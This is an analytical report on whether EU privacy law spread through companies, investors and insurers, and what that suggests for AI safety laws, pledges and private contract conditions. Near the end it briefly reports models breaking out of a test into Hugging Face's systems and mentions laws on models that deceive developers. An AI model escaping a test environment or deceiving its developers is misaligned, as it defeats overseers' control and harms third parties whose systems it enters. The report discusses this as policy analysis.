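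The study has no control group, because the GDPR could have affected any website, but Peukert and colleagues checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months earlier, could explain the results. Requests to Facebook's servers fell in most groups after the scandal, but fell much more after the GDPR.

Private companies may have caused the drop in the autumn of 2018. Apple released a version of its Safari browser in September that blocked cookies used to follow people between sites, and Firefox took a similar step in October. Peukert and colleagues only speculate about the connection, but if they are right, two browser makers affected sites around the world within weeks. A website can replace a fund or an insurer more easily than it can replace a popular browser.

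### What companies promised

Outsiders can see trackers but not most of what a company does with data, so other researchers have read the privacy policies in which companies describe their data practices. American regulators can punish a company that breaks its own policy.

For *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 heavily visited websites every week for two years. For the 357 sites run from outside the EU, nearly all by American companies, he collected the version shown to American visitors. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, almost 20 per cent of the text in the average American policy was new, far more than at any other time. Google and Facebook rewrote more than three-quarters of their policies, applied the changes worldwide, and became the standard examples of the Brussels effect.

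Most of the others did much less. Thirty-seven per cent of the American sites added nothing between April and July 2018. Amazon and Facebook's WhatsApp changed their European policies but not their American ones.

Frankenreiter then had researchers read the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites and score them on nine requirements of the GDPR, such as telling people they can have their data erased. The European sites' average score rose from 1.57 in April 2018 to 6.13 in October. By October, American sites averaged 2.98 for European visitors but 1.23 for American ones. Forty-four of the 150 American sites had improved the rights of Americans, ten had reduced them, and only ten met more than half the requirements for Americans.

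A company that starts with one privacy standard for all users can later vary it by jurisdiction. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user request erasure of their data, but from January 2019 it offered complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Contracting for Personal Data*, they asked whether contract law is a good way to govern deals in personal data, and noticed that American privacy policies were changing. They later compared the policies of 177 companies before and after the GDPR, a study they discuss in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. Seventy-five per cent used exactly the same wording for residents of the EU and the United States.

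### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Envato, a marketplace for digital designs, had one policy for everyone, but it gave some rights only to users in the European Economic Area. In Frankenreiter's sample, 58 of the 150 American sites favoured Europeans. The other 92, or 61 per cent, did not, but many of them gave few of these rights to anyone. That 61 per cent is not very far from the 75 per cent, and Davis himself says that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

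The studies also covered different companies. Frankenreiter looked at the most popular sites, while Peukert and colleagues found that the fall in trackers came mostly from less popular ones. They found little change at sites in the worldwide top 1,000, which fits Frankenreiter's results.

The researchers also differ over why some companies adopted a single standard. If companies mainly wanted to avoid the cost of running two systems, those with many European users should have been more likely to adopt one standard, and large sites less likely, because they can spread the cost of a second system over more visitors. Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to apply one standard to everyone. So were adult and dating sites, whose customers have obvious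 reasons to care about privacy. He concludes that reputation and customer demand probably mattered more than cost, although 70 sites is a small sample.

Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that the strongest predictor was whether the company had an office in the EU. They suggest that European colleagues and lawyers persuade the American side of the company to take the rules seriously. Large websites are more likely to have EU offices, which could also explain Frankenreiter's finding about size. But an EU office also gives regulators a local entity to act against and can bring more of a company's data use under the GDPR, so some of what looks like persuasion may be ordinary legal compliance.

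None of this shows that companies collect less data. *Privacy policies and consumer data extraction*, which covers more than 5,000 American firms, finds that policies have become longer and more transparent as regulation has changed, but that firms do not necessarily rely less on data collection. Climate pledges showed the same gap between public commitments and changes in conduct.

### Counting the copied laws

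The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has counted the countries with a national data privacy law since long before the GDPR.

| Start of year | Countries with a data privacy law | Increase over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | – |
| 2017 | 120 | 11 |
| 2019 | 132 | 12 |
| 2021 | 145 | 13 |
| 2023 | 162 | 17 |
| 2025 | 172 | 10 |

The number of countries with data privacy laws grew about as fast before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 as it did afterward, so the GDPR can't be the main reason that countries pass such laws. Its predecessor, a 1995 directive, already restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weak protection, and many countries had copied that. The GDPR probably had more influence on the content of newer laws, such as larger fines and reach over foreign companies. A count of laws doesn't measure their content or how actively regulators enforce them.

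### How venture investors reacted

The GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups, at least for a while. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones and found that the European companies raised less money after May 2018. The published version used two commercial databases of deals. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, reports a major fall in the number of monthly deals within a year.

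The *Academic report* from IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, put the decline at 36 per cent. It also found that investment in European start-ups focused on privacy and security rose by 50 per cent, presumably from a much smaller base, so some investors saw the law as a business opportunity.

Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate the loss. If an American fund responded by moving $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two would widen by $20 million, though Europe would have lost only $10 million. Later research therefore separated investors by where they came from. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* summarises the results, which use data from 2014 to 2019. American investment in EU deals fell by 13 per cent, or about $1.6 billion a year, while investment by EU investors did not fall significantly. The American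 decline eased over time and was sharpest for ventures that depend on data and for those raising money for the first time.

The American tax cut of December 2017 could have produced part of this pattern, since it made investing at home more attractive to Americans and didn't affect Europeans. But it wouldn't explain why data-related ventures lost the most.

A likelier explanation is that foreign investors found it harder to judge whether a start-up complied. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* when the lead investor and the start-up were not in the same state or union. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, the newest version of the transatlantic research, that established American investors also led fewer European rounds and invested alone less often.

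After the GDPR, American investors gave up some of the lead investor's role to investors closer to the company. The lead investor normally does most of the due diligence and negotiates the terms, so it is best placed to set conditions. A strict law in one region may therefore weaken foreign investors' influence over standards there, at least until they learn to assess compliance.

These studies measure how much investors paid and who led the deals, but not what investors asked for. They would therefore show no change if a fund invested as before but demanded a better privacy programme.

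### When privacy entered deal checklists

The evidence is clearer for buyers of whole companies. In July 2016 the telephone company Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's main business for $4.83 billion. Yahoo then disclosed two enormous thefts of user data, and in February 2017, more than a year before regulators could enforce the GDPR, the companies cut the price by $350 million. Verizon was concerned about breaches that had already happened and the American lawsuits and lost customers that would follow.

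The best-known European case began when the hotel group Marriott bought its rival Starwood in September 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014, and Marriott did not discover them until September 2018. The breach affected an estimated 339 million guest records. In July 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced it intended to fine Marriott £99.2 million under the GDPR. It said Marriott had not done enough due diligence on Starwood, and the Commissioner added that a company's legal responsibility for data could include making proper checks when it buys another company.

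In its final decision, in October 2020, the ICO cut the fine to £18.4 million, roughly 0.2 per cent of the $13 billion or so that Marriott had paid for Starwood. It accepted that a buyer may get only limited access to a competitor's systems before a takeover, and it based the penalty on Marriott's security failures after 25 May 2018. The case showed buyers that they inherit the target's weaknesses and must keep looking for them after the deal closes.

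By then, privacy was already a common topic in deals. In November 2018 Merrill, which provides online document rooms for mergers, published a survey of deal professionals in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Fifty-five per cent said they had worked on a deal that did not go ahead because of concerns about the target's data protection and GDPR compliance. The question covered any deal in a person's experience, and several advisers may have had the same one in mind, so the figure is not the share of deals that failed for this reason. Merrill also had an interest in the result, because it sells a product that makes such checks easier. Even so, the survey shows buyers acting on privacy within six months of the law taking effect, which is more than anyone has documented for AI safety.

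### Did investors create the norm or carry it?

Nearly all this evidence suggests that investors spread a norm that the law had made expensive to ignore. European law had required companies to have a legal ground for using personal data since the 1990s, and consent for most cookies since 2009. Investors who cared about these practices for their own sake could have asked about them before 2018, but there appears to be no record of venture funds doing so widely. The changes in 2018 were mainly that fines grew and more foreign companies were exposed to them. The Yahoo case is a partial exception, though the buyer there also responded to a cost it could see.

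The questions fit the same explanation, because they concern a target's compliance with the GDPR, which is an existing legal duty. A fund that created a norm would ask for more than the law requires, such as deleting data that a company could legally keep.

Investors can still be useful when they pass on a norm that comes from regulation, because a fund examines each company before investing, while regulators can't inspect every start-up. The index provider that wrote to companies about climate targets played a similar role, as its request was also based on an EU regulation.

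It is less clear whether investors spread privacy standards to companies that the law did not cover. Researchers could test this by using Frankenreiter's method to score the privacy policies of American start-ups with no European customers before and after each funding round. If start-ups with a new European investor adopted GDPR rights more often than similar ones with a new American investor, the investor would be the likely cause. Most of the data needed is already available in deal databases and web archives.

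### What carries over to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would spread as the GDPR had, through both companies' practices and foreign laws. They thought the companies most likely to change their practices were large American technology firms with products the Act classifies as "high-risk", such as hiring software.

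South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, while Colorado passed one on high-risk systems earlier that year but then postponed it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are too recent or too far off for anyone to measure their effect on companies, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

Some companies accepted European standards for general-purpose models, and others treated the EU as a separate market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. In 2024, Meta had said it would keep its next image-and-text models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 3.2 then barred people and companies based in the EU from using those models directly. Bradford's theory does not fit well when a company can leave one region out of a release.

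The privacy studies suggest which AI rules companies will apply everywhere. Companies could easily limit privacy rights and notices to Europeans, and AI companies can do the same with content filters, opt-outs and release dates. Safety testing and security are much harder to limit to one region. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon covers users in every country. Protecting a model's weights from theft can't be limited to Europe either. The practices that matter most for catastrophic risk are therefore the most likely to spread, provided the developer wants European customers.

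The table applies Bradford's conditions to EU rules on frontier AI and to a condition set by a single investor.

| Condition | EU privacy law | EU rules on frontier AI | One investor's safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | About 450 million people | The same | A small part of the available money |
| Regulatory capacity | National regulators with large fines | A new AI Office, still building expertise | Few funds can assess a model |
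| Stringent standards | Stricter than US federal law | Stricter than US federal law | Rarely stricter than existing law |
| Inelastic targets | Europeans stay in Europe | The same | Founders can choose another investor |
| Non-divisibility | Low for rights and notices | High for testing and security, low for filters | High if the contract covers the whole company |

An investor does worse than the EU on most of these conditions, mainly because a company can easily find money elsewhere. But an investor has the advantage that its contract can cover everything the company does, whereas the GDPR doesn't cover an American company's dealings with American users. A fund could require a developer to apply the EU's code of practice to all its models, including in markets where no law requires it. There appears to be no public example of a fund doing so.

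## Market conditions and AI laws compared by date and reach

Hardly any investors or insurers have set a safety condition for frontier developers, although they should be able to do so easily before a law takes effect. A contract binds a company as soon as both sides sign it, while a legislature may debate for years and then give companies another year to prepare. Nearly all the steps that came before legislation were pledges the developers made themselves, often at a government's request.

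### The timetable of laws and official pledges

| Law | Adopted | First duties | Later duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | Labels on AI-made content, September 2025 |
| EU AI Act | May 2024 | Banned uses, February 2025; general-purpose models, August 2025 | High-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | – |
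| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | – |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Registration and incident reports, January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits, January 2028 |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to apply technical standards that are still unfinished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gained time. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave the Commission's AI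 Office wider powers to supervise those models.

The three American laws share most of their wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

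California nearly required audits first. In 2024 its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary, but the governor vetoed it. His expert group then recommended the approach behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes that approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims.

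China's measures apply to chatbots and similar services that a company offers to the public on the mainland, but not to models it uses only internally. Providers of influential services must pass a security assessment, in which officials test how the model answers. The measures mainly concern forbidden political content, along with discrimination and privacy.

The White House has relied on pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed it up as a request to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical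 controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

An earlier set of pledges had a similar gap. In July 2023 seven American developers promised the Biden administration that they would do security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", but the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023).

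### Five practices and their first dates

The next table counts a condition only if it bound a real company, so questionnaires and unsigned model clauses don't qualify.

| Practice | First investor or insurer condition | First pledge | First binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | None known | September 2023: Anthropic | January 2026: large frontier developers (California) |
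| Outside testing | 2018: Munich Re's clients | July 2023: seven American developers | August 2023: public chatbots (China) |
| Independent audit | April 2025: Armilla's clients | September 2026: the accord's six signatories | July 2023: employers using hiring software (New York City) |
| Incident reporting | Before AI: holders of liability policies, who report claims to their insurer | July 2023: the same seven developers, in part | August 2025: developers of the most capable models sold in the EU |
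| Whistleblower protection | None known | October 2024: Anthropic, for reports inside the company | January 2026: frontier developers, for their safety staff (California) |

Insurers came first in two rows of the table, but the practices they required were narrow. Munich Re measured whether a client's system was accurate enough to insure, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Liability insurers have always wanted prompt notice of a claim, but the notice stays between the client and the insurer, so nobody else learns from the accident.

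The table also makes private conditions look better than they are. An insurer's first date can reflect a single client signing, whereas SB 53 bound every large frontier developer in California on the same day.

If only frontier developers count, the investor and insurer column is almost empty. The main exception involves OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest strategic investor. By 2022 they had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed their most capable models before release. The board predates every pledge and law in the table. But the contract behind it is private, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft made the board a condition of its investment. Microsoft was supposed to benefit from the board's reviews but also had a commercial reason to skip them, and it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

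For these developers, the comparison is therefore mostly between pledges and laws. Pledges came before laws by about 27 months on safety frameworks, 24 months on incident reporting and 15 months on whistleblowers. On audits they will come a year before, if the six companies hire auditors on time. The lead on outside testing is harder to measure. The EU has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since August 2025, but the Act lets a developer do much of that work itself. The accompanying code of practice asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions.

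The time from proposal to first bound company shows a similar pattern.

| Demand | First public proposal | First company bound | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House accord's external auditors | September 2026 | December 2026, if companies comply | 3 months |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| AIUC-1, the insurance standard for AI agents | 2025 | 2026 | About a year or less |
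| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Safety frameworks in California, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| Responsible Innovation Labs' commitments for venture funds | November 2023 | None known | 37 months so far |

These intervals depend on the starting date. The EU's first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so 51 months overstates how long those rules took. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the transparency rules on 9 July 2025, and they took effect less than six months later. But companies had been arguing about similar rules since early 2024, so they could first have seen a law coming then.

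China's regulator went from draft to binding rule faster than most insurers could design a product, partly because it did not need parliamentary approval.

The quick pledges were not independent of the law either. The accord's signatories promised outside auditors less than three months after Illinois had made audits compulsory, and two years after California's legislature had voted for them. They may have acted partly to shape or forestall a stricter federal rule, in which case the law prompted them to act before it bound them.

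### Which developers are out of reach

Chinese developers raise much of their money at home. Zhipu took investment in 2025 from funds linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid its costs. Alibaba has backed Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax while selling its own models. None of these investors is known to have asked for a safety practice that Chinese regulators did not already require. Chinese insurers' AI policies don't appear to require safety tests either.

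American outbound investment rules remove some of the investors who might ask Chinese developers about their safety practices. Since January 2025, the Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, among other categories. The state safety laws start at 10²⁶, so a Chinese model between the two thresholds falls under the investment ban but not under California's safety law.

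The Treasury's rules make an exception for shares traded on an exchange, including Hong Kong's, where Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026. But the exception doesn't apply if the investor gets rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. An American fund can therefore own shares in these companies as long as it doesn't take the board seat or special information rights it would need to set a safety condition.

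Ordinary shareholders in Hong Kong have less access to shareholder proposals than those in North America. Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China, where company law lets holders of 1 per cent of the shares put a proposal to a meeting. In Canada, $2,000 of shares can be enough. A listing also brings in insurers, because Hong Kong's governance code expects companies to arrange cover for legal action against their directors. These insurers mostly worry about claims that a company misled its shareholders. A prospectus that admitted to poor safety testing would protect them from such claims as well as good testing would.

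EU law reaches further than either group. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Chinese company with no office in Europe could still contest a fine, though, as Clearview AI did. China is best able to enforce its law against Chinese companies, but the tests in that law were designed for a different kind of danger.

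Gulf states both invest in AI and develop it. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign fund in Anthropic, without any known safety conditions. The clearest case of an investor binding a foreign AI company is an American investment in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and took a seat on its board. The deal included a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, backed by the American and Emirati governments. The condition served national security, since American officials wanted to keep advanced chips and models away from China, and Microsoft imposed it on their behalf. But G42 accepted foreign rules to get the money, as the market argument predicts.

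Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can finance AI from their other businesses and insure some of their risks themselves, so a venture fund can't influence them by withholding money. Lenders might be able to, because these companies have started to borrow on a large scale. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 alone. A bond contract could include a safety condition, but none of these companies' bonds is known to have one, and a company with that much income could probably borrow from lenders who made fewer demands.

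Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The publisher's investors and insurers can influence what happens before publication, but afterwards the publisher cannot recall the model or see who removes its safeguards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so a large publisher must release its risk assessment when it publishes the model. A publisher that got similar performance from less computing power would fall outside the law.

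Insurers have one advantage here because a certificate such as AIUC-1 tests the finished product. An American call centre that builds its agent on a Chinese open-weight model has to pass the same tests as one that uses Claude, so the insurer sets a minimum standard for products built on a model whose developer it has never dealt with. The tests would catch an agent that leaks customers' data, but they don't cover what a criminal could do with the downloaded model.

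### Who checks, and what a breach costs

| Demand | Who checks | Largest penalty | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Keep the model out of the EU |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Write a vague framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general and financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Write a vague framework |
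| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditor from 2028, and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Write a vague framework, or follow an equivalent federal rule |
| China's generative AI measures | Internet regulator | Suspension of the service | Offer the service only abroad |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | None | Withdraw |
| Warranty to a venture fund | The investor | Usually the sum invested | Disclose the fault before signing |
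| AIUC-1 insurance | Auditor, with quarterly tests | Loss of the certificate, perhaps of cover | Choose a less demanding insurer |

The American fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million, or 3 per cent, though it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

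In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges at least three breaches of the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It tested the later models under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

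If a court agreed with the watchdog on three breaches, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. In 2025, it stood to lose up to $20 billion from SoftBank if it missed its restructuring deadline, more than 6,000 times as much. Investors can threaten a company with far larger losses than an American state can, but no investor is known to have used that power to demand safety.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that under SB 53 companies choose their own rules and must then follow them. This gives lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible, since a company that had never mentioned risk tiers could not have broken a promise to publish them.

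The law can also miss serious events. SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Illinois text, which uses similar definitions, suggests why. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer but excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident seems to have changed OpenAI's position faster than any shareholder has.

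Whistleblower protections have stronger enforcement, since employees in California can sue on their own behalf and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The Illinois law likewise protects people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on general employment law.

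Laws can also be postponed or overridden. The EU proposed and passed its postponement in eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. In the United States, DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but a court or Congress could still override the laws of all three states.

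Even so, removing a law takes a public process in which opponents can object. A venture fund can drop a safety clause from its next deal without telling anyone, and an insurer can drop a requirement at renewal if a rival is winning its clients. Private conditions probably last longest when large customers also insist on them, because a supplier that abandoned them would lose sales as well as insurance cover.

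### Where law and markets could work together

The Illinois audit requirement is the most promising link between AI law and market conditions. From 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can't tie the auditor's pay to the result. An insurer could make the full report a condition of cover, and investors could ask for it before a funding round. Either would get evidence that no fund or insurer acting alone has been able to demand from a popular developer.

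The insurer probably could not do the audit itself. The Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and an insurer that pays the developer's claims arguably has one. AIUC, which both tests agents and arranges their insurance, might therefore need restructuring before it could serve frontier developers in Illinois. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers have rarely done formal audits.

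The audit covers whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report. A fund could address what the states have left out by making its investment conditional on a specific promise in the published framework, such as outside tests for biological risks before every release. In all three states, a developer that broke the promise could then be fined as well as anger its investor, and the fund would not have to sue. No fund is known to have tried this.

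New York may help insurers avoid the lack of data that hampered cyber insurance. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that incident reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains authority over large AI developers outside finance. From January 2028 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which underwriters could use to set prices and conditions. However, New York's definition of a critical incident is close to California's and may not cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, so the office's report could be almost empty even in a year with several of them.
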